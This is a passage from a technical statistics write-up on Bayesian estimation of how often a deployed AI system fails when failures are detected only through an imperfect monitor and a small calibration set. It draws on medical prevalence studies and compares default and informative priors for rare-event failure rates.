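With 150 flags in 100,000 conversations, the flag rate is very probably between 0.13% and 0.18%. Treating it as exactly 0.15% makes the posterior easy to follow.

The false positive rate then cannot exceed 0.15%, because at any higher rate benign conversations alone would produce more flags than the monitor raised. The calibration data alone do not exclude higher rates, since they give the posterior Beta(3, 1999), which has 42% of its probability above 0.15%. The deployment flags rule out that part, and the rest is very nearly the joint model's posterior for the false positive rate. Each remaining rate implies a prevalence through the adjusted count formula. The table assumes a sensitivity of 85%.

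| False positive rate | False alarms among the 150 flags | Implied prevalence | Chance of exactly 2 flags in 2,000 benign cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.176% | 0% |
| 0.025% | 25 | 0.147% | 7.6% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 0.118% | 18.4% |
| 0.075% | 75 | 0.088% | 25.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.059% | 27.1% |
| 0.125% | 125 | 0.029% | 25.7% |
| 0.15% | 150 | 0% | 22.4% |

Under uniform priors, the posterior density of each prevalence is proportional to its value in the last column. The density peaks at 0.059%, the adjusted count, but the peak is very flat. At a prevalence of zero, the density is 83% of its maximum, because a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.15% would quite often flag two of 2,000 benign cases.

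The table also shows that raising the false positive rate by 0.01 percentage points lowers the estimated prevalence by about 0.012 points. Both combinations fit the deployment flags equally well, so only the 2,000 benign calibration cases provide evidence for one over the other. Sensitivity again has little effect. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% lowers the estimated prevalence only from 0.063% to 0.056%.

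The posterior median prevalence is about 0.07%, allowing for the remaining uncertainty in the flag rate and the sensitivity. The prevalence has a 95% probability of being below 0.144%, roughly a 25% chance of being above 0.1%, and about a 7% chance of being below 0.01%. The Wald interval for the same data ran from −0.107% to 0.224%.

A central 95% interval would run from 0.004% to about 0.155%. A central interval always cuts 2.5% of the probability from the lower end, so under a continuous prior it excludes zero whatever the data, and its positive lower limit is not evidence that failures exist. The shortest 95% interval runs from zero to 0.144%, the same as the one-sided interval, because the density at zero is higher than the density at the upper limit.

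Gelman and Carpenter report the shortest interval for this reason in their analysis of the Santa Clara antibody survey, in which 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. The test was also positive for 103 of 122 people known to have been infected and 2 of 401 known not to have been. If the specificity were known to be 99.5% and the sensitivity 80%, the estimated prevalence would be 1.3% with a standard error of 0.3 points, which would appear to be well above zero. The joint model instead gives a 95% interval from 0 to 1.8%. The survey's first report gave a range of 2.5% to 4.2% after reweighting the sample to match the county's population. Gelman and Carpenter conclude that the data are not strong evidence of a substantial prevalence.

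### When the flags contradict the calibration data

In a joint model, deployment data also change the estimates of the error rates. The monitor's false positive rate has a mean of 0.15% given the calibration data alone, and about 0.09% once the deployment flags are included.

Larremore, Fosdick and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing prevalence estimates for a novel pathogen by reducing uncertainty*, describe a sharper conflict. A test is negative for 95 of 100 uninfected controls, which suggests a specificity of 95%. In a survey of 1,000 people, it is positive for only ten, although a specificity of 95% should produce about 50 false positives alone. The joint model resolves this by raising its estimate of the specificity. The paper gives a revised mean of 96.1%, but that looks too low, since it would still imply about 39 false positives. Integrating the posterior given in the paper yields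 a mean of about 98.7%.

This kind of adjustment can hide a poor fit between the model and the data. Suppose again that the monitor had flagged nine of its 2,000 benign calibration cases, which makes the adjusted count −0.35%. The joint model would instead report an upper bound of about 0.06%, less than half the bound with two false alarms, because a higher false positive rate leaves fewer flags to attribute to real failures. Yet even if there were no failures, the false positive rate that best fits both samples would be about 0.16%, and at that rate the chance of nine or more false alarms in 2,000 cases would be about one in 200.

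An analyst who uses the joint model should therefore still calculate the unclipped adjusted count, or check how surprising each count is under the fitted model. Flor and colleagues suggest that when the adjusted count is impossible, it may be better not to correct for misclassification until it is clear how reliable the error rates are.

### Computing the posterior

The joint posterior has no simple closed form, but with only three unknowns a computer can evaluate it directly on a *grid*:

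1. Choose closely spaced values for the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false positive rate.
2. Calculate the prior times the three binomial probabilities at every combination.
3. Divide by the total, so that the results sum to one.
4. Add up the probability at each prevalence.

The grid needs fine spacing near zero. A grid with 200 evenly spaced prevalences between 0 and 1 has a step of 0.5 percentage points, so the monitor's whole posterior would fit between the first two points. An R script accompanying Diggle's *Estimating prevalence using an imperfect test* (2011) uses this kind of numerical integration with 20 points by default. According to its comments, 20 points were enough for every example the author tried but may not be for all inputs.

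*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) instead generates a long sequence of random draws, each depending on the one before. The share of draws that fall in a region estimates its posterior probability, so the share below 0.1%, for example, estimates the probability that the prevalence is below 0.1%. Flor and colleagues ran three chains for each dataset, discarded the early draws and kept at least 20,000. Because successive draws resemble each other, these gave about as much information as 10,000 independent draws.

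One MCMC method, the *Gibbs sampler*, suits this problem because the model would be easy to fit if the true labels were known. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, applied it to medical tests with no *gold standard*, meaning no perfectly accurate test to compare them with. Their method treats the missing labels as further unknowns. For the monitor it would alternate between two steps:

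1. Given the current three rates, draw the number of real failures among the 150 flagged conversations and among the 99,850 unflagged ones. Starting from the adjusted count, these would be about 50 and 9.
2. Given those numbers, draw new rates from beta distributions. With 50 and 9, the prevalence comes from Beta(60, 99942), the sensitivity from Beta(221, 40), and the false positive rate from Beta(103, 101840).

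The method works but can be slow. In the second step, the new false positive rate is typically within about 0.01 percentage points of the old one, but its posterior covers most of the range from 0 to 0.15%, so the chain has to cross that range in small steps. With ten million conversations, each step would be about a tenth as long, and a random walk would need roughly a hundred times as many steps. *Bayesian Inference for Population Attributable Measures from Under-identified Models* (Pirikahu, Jones and Hazelton, 2021) describes the same difficulty in models whose posterior lies along a narrow ridge. Standard samplers can converge very slowly there, or fail, and the problem gets worse as the data grow.

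A change of variables avoids the ridge. Pirikahu and colleagues adapt a general method that rewrites such models in terms of quantities the data measure directly. In the binary model this means replacing the prevalence with the flag rate:

1. Draw the flag rate from Beta(151, 99851), the sensitivity from Beta(171, 31) and the false positive rate from Beta(3, 1999).
2. Discard the draw if the flag rate is below the false positive rate or above the sensitivity.
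3. Calculate the adjusted count from the three rates, and give it a weight of one divided by (sensitivity − false positive rate).

The weights come from the change of variables and are almost constant here. About 58% of the draws remain after the second step, and together they reproduce the posterior under uniform priors. For the monitor, the joint model therefore amounts to calculating the adjusted count for many plausible sets of rates and discarding the impossible ones.

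### What flags alone can't identify

A model is *nonidentified* if different values of its unknowns predict exactly the same distribution of data. No amount of such data can distinguish those values. Joseph and colleagues point out that one imperfect test leaves three unknowns but only one free number in the data, the count of positives. A flag rate of 0.15% could mean that there are no failures and the false positive rate is 0.15%, that 0.15% of conversations are failures and the monitor is perfect, or that half are failures and the monitor catches 0.3% of them with no false alarms.

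Bayes' rule still gives a posterior in this situation, but it is too wide to be useful. With uniform priors on all three unknowns and no calibration data, the monitor's flags would give a central 95% interval for the prevalence from about 0.06% to 99.94%. The posterior is symmetric around 50%, because swapping the two classes and their flag probabilities leaves the flag rate unchanged. Assuming that the monitor does better than chance removes this symmetry, but the interval still runs from about 0.03% to 83%.

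Information about the error rates has to come from another source. Joseph and colleagues used expert opinion to analyze tests for the parasite *Strongyloides* in 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983. Stool examinations were positive for 25% of the refugees and blood tests for 77%. A panel of experts put the sensitivity of the stool examination between 5% and 45% and its specificity between 90% and 100%.

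| Data used | Median prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stool examination | 74% | 41% to 98% |
| Blood test | 80% | 23% to 99% |
| Both | 76% | 52% to 91% |

From the stool results alone, the median prevalence is three times the share of positives. This estimate depends heavily on the panel's belief that the examination misses most infections. The data constrained the sensitivity from below, since a test with few false positives can't be positive for 25% of people unless its sensitivity is at least about 25%. They did little to constrain it from above, and its upper limit stayed at 47%.

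A second imperfect test helps but does not by itself identify the model. With two tests there are five unknowns, and the data can determine only three quantities (Gustafson, 2005, *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*). One remedy is to split the population into two groups with different prevalences but the same error rates, which gives six unknowns and six quantities. Even then, identification can be too weak to be useful. In one of Gustafson's examples, with 2,000 people and an average prevalence of 30%, the typical error in the estimated prevalence was about 12 percentage points when the two groups' prevalences differed by 10 points, and about half that when they differed by 20.

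This remedy looks unpromising for rare failures, because groups whose prevalences are all close to zero cannot differ by much. It also assumes that the tests err independently within each class, which may not hold for two language-model judges because they could easily misclassify the same conversations. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* continues this line of work with four tests for chlamydia, and allows two of them to be correlated because both detect the bacterium's DNA.

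### More unlabelled data with a fixed calibration set

A calibration set makes the model identifiable because each error rate then has its own data. The prevalence estimate converges to the true value if all three samples grow, but it may not if only the unlabelled sample grows.

Running the monitor on more conversations would barely lower the upper 95% bound on prevalence, which is 0.144% with 100,000 conversations and 150 flags. The bound would be about 0.19% with only 10,000 conversations and 15 flags, and about 0.139% with unlimited conversations if the flag rate stayed at 0.15%. With unlimited conversations, the company would know the flag rate exactly, but every false positive rate below it would still be possible, and each would imply a different prevalence.

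Pirikahu and colleagues call the distribution that remains with unlimited data the *limiting posterior distribution*. In their nonidentified models, it is the prior restricted to the parameter combinations that fit the data perfectly. For the monitor, information from the calibration set takes the place of that prior. Reporting only that a sample contains millions of conversations can therefore give a false impression of precision.

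An analyst who doesn't want to assign probabilities to the error rates can set limits on them instead. If the analyst knew only that the monitor's false positive rate was between 0.05% and 0.12%, a flag rate of 0.15% and a sensitivity of 85% would imply a prevalence between 0.035% and 0.118%. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the narrowest valid bounds of this kind when both error rates are uncertain. In the paper's setting, the possible pairs of sensitivity and specificity lie along a line, and ignoring that relationship makes the bounds on prevalence wider than necessary.

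### Several classes and several outputs

Ziegler and Czyż extend the joint model to any number of classes, and the judge can have more possible outputs than there are classes. For example, a company could estimate separate prevalences for dangerous medical advice, leaked personal data and harmless conversations, using a judge that can also answer "unsure".

A matrix φ replaces the two error rates. Its entry φ_*yk* is the probability that the classifier gives output *k* to a case of class *y*, so each row sums to one. For the monitor the rows are (*s*, 1 − *s*) for failures and (*f*, 1 − *f*) for benign conversations. If π′_*y* is the prevalence of class *y* in the unlabelled data, the probability of output *k* there is

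π′_1 φ_1*k* + π′_2 φ_2*k* + … + π′_*L* φ_*Lk*

where *L* is the number of classes. Multinomial distributions, which extend the binomial to more than two outcomes, describe the counts. The labelled data have a separate set of prevalences, so enriching the calibration set with failures doesn't raise the estimate for deployment, provided the priors on the two sets are independent.

The model needs only the number of cases with each output, split by true class in the labelled data. These counts are *sufficient*, so the individual cases add no further information about the unknowns. The monitor has six counts: 170 and 30, 2 and 1,998, and 150 and 99,850. Once a program has counted the cases, each step of the MCMC calculation takes as long for a thousand conversations as for a billion. The method is called BayesianCC by Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) in *Estimating prevalence with precision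 and accuracy*, and also Bayesian ACC, after "adjusted classify and count". They note that it is available in QuaPy, a Python library for quantification. The three authors' own method applies similar counts to ranges of classifier scores.

The usual estimators for several classes solve a set of linear equations, and the solution becomes unstable when the classifier gives similar outputs for two classes. Ziegler and Czyż simulated a classifier that recognised class 1 in 96% of cases but could barely distinguish class 2 from class 3. With 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, the Bayesian posterior gave a good estimate of the prevalence of class 1 and showed wide uncertainty about the other two. Bootstrapped versions of three standard estimators did poorly on all three classes, and two of these estimators often gave negative values.

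### The consistency theorem

Ziegler and Czyż prove that their model recovers the true prevalences as the data grow, under four conditions:

1. The matrix φ is the same in the labelled and unlabelled populations.
2. The true φ has rank *L*, meaning that no class's row is a weighted combination of the others, and all its entries are above zero.
3. Every class has a prevalence above zero in both populations.
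4. The prior is continuous and positive everywhere.

Then, for any margin of error and any probability below one, there are labelled and unlabelled sample sizes at which the posterior's highest point falls within that margin of the truth with at least that probability. For a yes-or-no classifier, the rank condition is that the sensitivity and the false positive rate differ.

The theorem is much less reassuring when the prevalence is near zero. Its second condition excludes a classifier that never raises a false alarm, and its third excludes a system that never fails. The margin is also absolute, so a margin of 0.1 percentage points would allow an estimate of zero when the prevalence is 0.059%, as the monitor's is estimated to be. Even with unlimited unlabelled conversations, the developers would need about 400,000 labelled benign ones to reduce the standard error to a tenth of that prevalence.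 The theorem also does not establish how often credible intervals contain the true value at a given sample size.

Ziegler and Czyż advise against using the *maximum a posteriori* estimate, the posterior's highest point. With uniform priors, this point is the maximum-likelihood estimate, so for the binary model it is zero whenever the adjusted count is negative. Reporting it alone would therefore have the same problem as clipping negative estimates to zero. Ziegler and Czyż recommend using the whole posterior, or its mean if an application requires a single number.

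Ziegler and Czyż's main experiments do not test rare classes either. Their simulations had five classes, 1,000 labelled cases and, by default, 500 unlabelled cases and a classifier that was correct 85% of the time. One class had a prevalence between 50% and 90%, and the other four shared the rest equally, so no class fell below 2.5%, which is about 40 times the monitor's estimated prevalence. In the first version of the paper, they compared only maximum a posteriori estimates. In the final version, they scored posterior means by average absolute error. The Bayesian estimates did about as well as the standard corrections in most settings, and better when the classifier had fewer outputs than there were classes. But an absolute error of half a percentage point, which is small for a class that makes up 70% of the data, would be more than eight times the monitor's estimated prevalence.

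## How much does the prior decide when few or no true failures have been seen?

The previous section used uniform priors for the prevalence and both of the monitor's error rates. Statisticians also use several other default priors, and when the prevalence is near zero, the choice of prior can change the answer severalfold. The effect is easiest to see with perfect labels, because the prevalence is then the only unknown.

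### Zero failures and three failures in 1,000 cases

Suppose again that reviewers read 1,000 random conversations, label each one correctly and find no failures. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior then becomes a Beta(*a*, *b* + 1000) posterior. The table compares three priors. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, often called the Bayes-Laplace prior. Beta(0.5, 0.5) is the Jeffreys prior. Beta(0.1, 1) might suit an analyst who expects failures to be very rare. The bounds are one-sided, with 95% of the posterior probability below them.

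| Prior | Mean, no failures | Upper bound, no failures | Mean, three failures | Upper bound, three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.40% | 0.77% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.05% | 0.19% | 0.35% | 0.70% |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.31% | 0.64% |

With zero failures, the uniform prior's bound is five times as high as that of Beta(0.1, 1), and its posterior mean is ten times as high. With three failures, the bounds differ by 20%. With 30 failures, the posterior means would differ by 3%.

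The pattern follows from the formula for the posterior mean, which is (*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*) after *x* failures in *n* cases. Here *a* works as a count of imaginary failures and *b* as a count of imaginary non-failures. One imaginary failure changes the mean a lot when the real count is zero and very little when it is 30. The imaginary non-failures hardly matter next to 1,000 real ones. Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020), in *Classifier uncertainty*, describe the uniform prior as equivalent to two earlier observations for each rate. They call this "usually a questionable assumption" but still prefer the uniform prior to the other defaults.

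Real failures outweigh the prior this quickly only if the prior's density doesn't vanish too fast near zero. *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events* (2016) shows that the estimate's relative error can still become small when the density falls towards zero like a power of the rate, even a very high one. It also gives a counterexample in which the density falls exponentially. With a density proportional to exp(−1/*p*), for instance, an analyst would need well over a million cases to estimate a true rate of 0.1% accurately, even though a few thousand would already contain several failures.

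Predictions make the priors easier to judge. After 1,000 clean conversations, the probability that the next 1,000 are also clean is 50% under the uniform prior, 71% under the Jeffreys prior and 93% under Beta(0.1, 1).

The *Haldane prior*, Beta(0, 0), adds no imaginary cases. Its density is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, gives an argument for priors of this kind. Two physicists who measure time in different units should reach the same conclusion about how often a detector counts an event, which requires a prior proportional to one over the rate. But after 1,000 conversations with no failures, the Haldane prior gives a posterior proportional to (1 − *p*)^999/*p*. The area under this curve between 0.001% and 0.01% is about the same as between 0.0001% and 0.001%, and so on without end. The total area is infinite, so no scaling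 can turn the curve into a probability distribution. A single observed failure cancels the 1/*p* and makes the area finite.

Using very small positive parameters instead gives a valid but arbitrary posterior. Beta(0.01, 0.01) puts the upper bound at about 0.0003%, and smaller parameters can make it as low as the analyst likes. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, consider such priors more dangerous than the improper ones they approximate. MCMC usually fails to converge on an improper posterior, which alerts the analyst, but with very small positive parameters it returns an answer that looks normal.

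### What a flat prior assumes about rare events

Near zero, the density of a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1). Written as a density for the logarithm of *p*, it is proportional to *p*^*a*. Moving to a rate ten times smaller therefore divides the density by 10 for the uniform prior, by 3.2 for Jeffreys and by 1.3 for Beta(0.1, 1). For the Haldane prior it doesn't fall at all, which is why the total is infinite. The priors give these probabilities to each range before any data come in:

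| True failure rate | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 90% | 80% | 21% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% | 14% | 16% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% | 4.4% | 13% |
| Below 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 50% |

A uniform prior implies odds of 999 to 1 against a failure rate below 0.1%. Few people who run a deployed system would accept those odds. A Beta(0.1, 1) prior is extreme in the other direction, with a quarter of its probability on failure rates below one in a million.

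Each default prior is flat on some scale: the uniform prior on the rate itself, the Jeffreys prior on the arcsine of 2*p* − 1, and the Haldane prior on the log odds (*Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio*, 2013). As Agresti recounts, R. A. Fisher objected in 1956 that uniform priors on different scales lead to different results. Thomas Bayes, who proposed the uniform prior, may have had doubts about it himself, and *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood* gives them as part of the reason he did not publish his paper in his lifetime.

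The effect of a uniform prior also depends on how the analyst divides up the failures. Suppose a company tracks 20 types of failure and puts a uniform prior on the shares of all 21 categories, the 20 failure types plus harmless conversations. The prior then has the same effect as adding one imaginary failure of each type to the data. After 1,000 clean conversations, the estimated total failure rate is 20/1,021, or 2.0%, compared with 0.1% if the company had treated all failures as one category.

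### Why classifier errors prolong the prior's influence

Suppose a new monitor with a sensitivity of exactly 85% flags 50 of 100,000 conversations and raises no false alarms on 500 known benign ones. If reviewers had confirmed 50 failures in 100,000 conversations, the three priors above would give upper bounds within 2% of each other. But here we know only the combined number of real failures and false alarms.

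If the flag rate is exactly 0.05%, the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.05%, and the prevalence would fall from 0.059% to zero across that range. The calibration set barely narrows the range, because seeing no false alarms in 500 benign cases is certain if the false positive rate is zero and still 78% likely if it is 0.05%. Under uniform priors, the posterior density for the prevalence is therefore almost flat from zero to about 0.06%. It drops gradually at the upper end because the number of flags varies by chance.

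| Prior on prevalence | Prior on false positive rate | Median prevalence | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 0.032% | 0.061% |
| Uniform | Beta(0.1, 1) | 0.057% | 0.073% |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | Uniform | below 0.0001% | 0.039% |
| Jeffreys | Jeffreys | 0.033% | 0.065% |
| Uniform | Exactly zero | 0.060% | 0.074% |

A prior that favours tiny false positive rates raises the prevalence estimate, because the model then attributes more of the flags to real failures. A prior that favours tiny prevalences lowers it. Two Jeffreys priors give nearly the same figures as two uniform ones, but only because these effects roughly cancel. The upper bounds in the table differ by a factor of two, while the medians range from less than one in a million to six in ten thousand. More unlabelled conversations would not make the medians converge.

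The Jeffreys posterior also has a different shape, with one peak where nearly all flags are false and another where nearly all are real. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reports a second peak at zero for the Santa Clara antibody survey and cites it as a reason the delta method can miss much of the uncertainty. With uniform priors on all three rates, the survey's counts produce only one peak, so a second peak is a sign that the prior or some other part of the model treats zero differently from other values.

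Priors on quantities that seem to have little to do with false alarms can have the same effect. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *When Bayes goes bad*, investigated a puzzling result from a survey of blood donors in Melbourne in late 2020. The test was positive for 77 of 4,799 donors, and for 3 of 800 samples taken before the pandemic. The estimated prevalence kept falling as the statisticians added variables such as postcode, sex and age group to a regression model to correct for differences between donors and residents.

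Their simulations suggested that the estimates fell because of the weak priors on the regression coefficients. As the model gained variables, those priors jointly became stronger and pulled the estimates for different groups of donors together. This changed the estimated specificity, which in turn lowered the estimated prevalence. The correction was not the cause, because the estimates fell in the same way when they used the model to predict the prevalence among the donors, which needs no such correction.

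Kuh and colleagues model specificity with a beta distribution whose parameters are the counts of correct negatives and false positives, Beta(797, 3). This is equivalent to using the Haldane prior. It works with three false positives, but for the new monitor, with no false positives, it would give Beta(500, 0), which is not a valid distribution.

### The case for the uniform prior and the case for Jeffreys

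Frank Tuyl has defended the uniform prior in several papers. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) starts from the rule of three, the standard upper bound of 3/*n* after no events in *n* cases. Among the common default priors, only the uniform prior and Arnold Zellner's less familiar prior give about the same bound. A Jeffreys prior gives about 1.9/*n*. Its density is infinite at zero, so when no events are seen, it pulls the estimate toward zero, as the data do.

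In the same paper, Tuyl and colleagues correct a common misreading of the rule. Three is a bound on the average number of events in samples of size *n*, but some authors have wrongly used it as a limit for the number in the next sample. Under the uniform prior, the next sample contains *k* events with a probability of about (1/2)^(*k*+1). The probability of three or fewer events is 93.75%, just short of 95%, and the probability of four or fewer is 96.9%, so they suggest a "Rule of Four" for predictions.

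The main argument for the Jeffreys prior is that it gives the same answer on every scale. The Jeffreys rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring values of the unknown. For one case with failure rate *p*, the information is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the prior is proportional to *p*^(−1/2) × (1 − *p*)^(−1/2), which is Beta(0.5, 0.5). An analyst who applies the rule to the log odds instead of *p* gets an equivalent prior and the same posterior. The uniform prior lacks this property, and Berger and colleagues call that the main criticism of it. They regard the Jeffreys rule as optimal from many perspectives for regular models with a single unknown.

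For samples of up to 40 cases, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the central Jeffreys interval. But they consider the Jeffreys upper limit too low when no failures are seen, and they offer a modified version with a higher one. With no failures in 1,000 cases, the modification raises the upper limit from 0.25% to 0.37%, which is the Clopper-Pearson value.

Berger and colleagues themselves reject the Jeffreys prior when there are many categories. In their example, three observations fall into two of 1,000 categories. The Jeffreys prior adds half an imaginary case to every category, so the two categories with all the data together receive less than 1% of the estimated probability. A uniform prior would give them even less. They propose adding 1/*m* of a case to each of *m* categories, which gives the two categories about 50% and 25%.

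Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, replies that this prior is inadequate when some counts are zero. If a company tracks 1,000 categories of failure and sees no cases of one category in 1,000 conversations, the prior gives that category a 95% upper bound far below one in a trillion, which no sample of that size could justify. Tuyl prefers the uniform prior here too, although in a 2016 *Statistics Seminar* talk he makes an exception for data with relatively many zero counts, where he allows some categories to have a rate of practically zero.

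The uniform prior seems the safer default for putting an upper bound on a single rare failure rate. The Jeffreys prior's invariance is attractive, but it doesn't make a bound of 1.9/*n* any more believable to someone with no other information. Neither prior gives a good central estimate after a zero count, because the posterior mean is then almost entirely a product of the prior.

### Informative priors and the cost of being conservative

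Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that no default prior is truly noninformative when the count is zero. Every symmetric prior puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which is absurd for a rare event. They recommend that analysts instead use a prior that reflects what they already know.

Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent for radiology. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has reacted. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues choose a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and a 95% probability that the new rate is below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits these judgements. The posterior mean is 0.022% and the upper bound is 0.11%.

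These figures are much too low. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, 167 patients would have no reactions 78% of the time, so the data are weak evidence of any improvement. Yet the estimated risk falls to about a seventh of the old one. This happens because the prior's first parameter, 0.042, puts half of the prior probability below one in 500 million, which is inconsistent with expecting the new agent to resemble the old one. A Beta(1, 666) prior has the same mean but gives a posterior mean of 0.12% and an upper bound of 0.36%.

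Xue, Zito and Miller (2024) show in *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* that this mistake is easy to make. An analyst who expects a rate of about 0.1% and wants the prior to carry only as much weight as ten cases would naturally choose Beta(0.01, 9.99), which has a mean of 0.1%. But 96% of its probability lies below 0.1%, most of it extremely close to zero. With 100 observations and a true rate of 0.1%, the shortest 95% credible intervals contain the true rate only about 10% of the time, because about 90% of such samples have no failures and give intervals that end below it.

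The paper's remedy is to choose the beta distribution with the highest density at the expected rate, for a given weight or variance. With a weight of ten cases, this is roughly Beta(0.23, 9.77), which has 38% of its probability on rates below 0.1%. However, its mean is about 2.3%, so it is better for intervals than for averages. Whichever method analysts use, they should check the prior's percentiles as well as its mean.

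Second, Winkler and colleagues argue against deliberate caution, because a cautiously high false positive rate can make a disorder look less likely than it is. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. A "conservative" analyst might use the rule of three and take 3/13,000 as the false positive rate, which would put the probability that Casey had the disorder below 2%. With an informative Beta(1, 999) prior, the posterior mean false positive rate is 1/14,000 and the probability is 5.3%.

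The same thing can happen with prevalence. For the new monitor with 500 benign calibration cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the false positive rate, twelve times the flag rate. An analyst who used that figure as the false positive rate would count every flag as a false alarm and report that the system has no failures.

The argument is persuasive when the person who chooses the prior also makes the decision. It is weaker for published safety claims, because a company has an interest in a low failure rate and outsiders may not share its prior. Publishing the result under a default prior beside the result under the informative prior lets readers see how much of the reassurance comes from the data.

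In *Estimating the probability of events that have never occurred*, Gelman suggests using more common "precursor" events as a source of information for the prior. No US presidential election has depended on a single vote, and with about 50 elections a uniform prior would put the chance of a tie at 1/52. Gelman would rather estimate how often a state comes within 10,000 votes of a tie, and use a model to estimate the chance of an exact tie from that. An AI developer could count responses that came close to a serious failure, though the estimate would depend on the model that links near-failures to serious failures.

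### Priors from earlier versions of a system

The prior can draw on information from an earlier version of the same system. *Bayesian Modeling of Bovine Tuberculosis Prevalence for Enhanced Estimation and Control* does something similar for dairy herds, using a uniform prior for the first round of testing and basing later priors on earlier estimates. This makes sense if little changes between rounds, but a new version of an AI system may have been retrained specifically to change its failure rate.

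Suppose reviewers found 30 failures in 10,000 conversations with the old version, and none in 1,000 with the new one. If the failure rate were still 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 would contain no failures only about 5% of the time.

| Use of the old data | Prior | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | Beta(31, 9971) | 0.28% | 0.37% |
| One-tenth weight | Beta(4, 998) | 0.20% | 0.39% |
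| None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.10% | 0.30% |

If the old version's data are given full weight, seeing no failures in the new version hardly changes the estimate, because the prior assumes that both versions have the same failure rate. Counting each old conversation as a tenth of a case allows the rates to differ somewhat. If the old version were better than the new one, the full-weight prior would make the estimated failure rate too low. Old data about the classifier may be more useful than old data about the failures, provided that the classifier's error rates have stayed the same.

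### Putting some of the probability on exactly zero

A beta prior gives no probability to a prevalence of exactly zero, so the posterior doesn't either, however many clean cases the analyst sees. Suppose instead that, before sampling, the number of failures in a collection of *N* conversations is equally likely to be anything from zero to *N*. After a clean sample of *n*, the probability that the whole collection is clean is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1). For a clean sample of 1,000 from 100,000 conversations, that is only 1%.

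Jeffreys thought such probabilities were too small. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), he proposed assigning a share *k* of the prior probability to each of the two extremes, which here are no failures and nothing but failures. For a very large collection and *k* = 1/4, *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) gives the probability that every case is like the *n* sampled ones as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 3), which is 99.8% after 1,000 clean conversations. The 2020 paper calls the construction ingenious but ad hoc.

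That confidence depends mostly on the alternative to zero, which is the prior for nonzero failure rates. Suppose an analyst gives even odds to a failure rate of zero and to a rate drawn from the uniform prior. Under the uniform prior, a clean sample of 1,000 (one with no failures) has a probability of only 1/1,001, so it favours zero by about 1,000 to 1. If the alternative is instead Beta(1, 999), with a mean of 0.1%, a clean sample has a probability of about one half. The odds then move only to about 2 to 1, and the probability of zero is 67%. An analyst who puts probability on zero should therefore choose an alternative that reflects realistic rates for a rare failure.

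Epidemiologists use such priors to establish whether a population is free of a disease. Pateras and Kostoulas (2022) provide a web tool, *tPRiors*, in which the prevalence has a beta distribution with probability *w* and is zero with probability 1 − *w*. The analyst can also put a prior on *w*. Pateras and Kostoulas warn that leaving out the possibility of zero may bias the estimate and make intervals too narrow.

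With an imperfect test, the prior on specificity also affects the conclusion. *What is the role of Swiss domestic cats in environmental contamination* applies the model to a tapeworm, with a Beta(26, 2) prior for the test's specificity. That prior implies a false positive rate of about 7%, whereas an earlier study had found the parasite in 0.4% of Swiss cats. Under this prior, a handful of positive tests could all be false positives.

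Using a threshold avoids having to assign a separate prior probability to a rate of exactly zero. For malaria, *Freedom from infection* defines elimination as fewer than one infection per 10,000 people and reports the posterior probability of being below that level. This approach seems better suited to AI systems because, while a herd can be completely free of a disease, a language model that samples its responses at random can rarely be shown to have no chance of failing. The result still depends on the prior. After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the posterior probability of a failure rate below one in 10,000 is 10% under the uniform prior, 35% under Jeffreys and 83% under Beta(0.1, 1).

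### Bounds over a whole class of priors

An analyst can report the range of answers across a class of priors instead of defending one prior. Winkler and colleagues do this informally for the contrast agent. Across symmetric priors from Beta(1, 1) towards Beta(0, 0), the upper bound ranges from 1.8% to arbitrarily close to zero. Across beta priors with a mean of 0.15% and weights from 1 to 5,000 patients, it never exceeds 0.4%.

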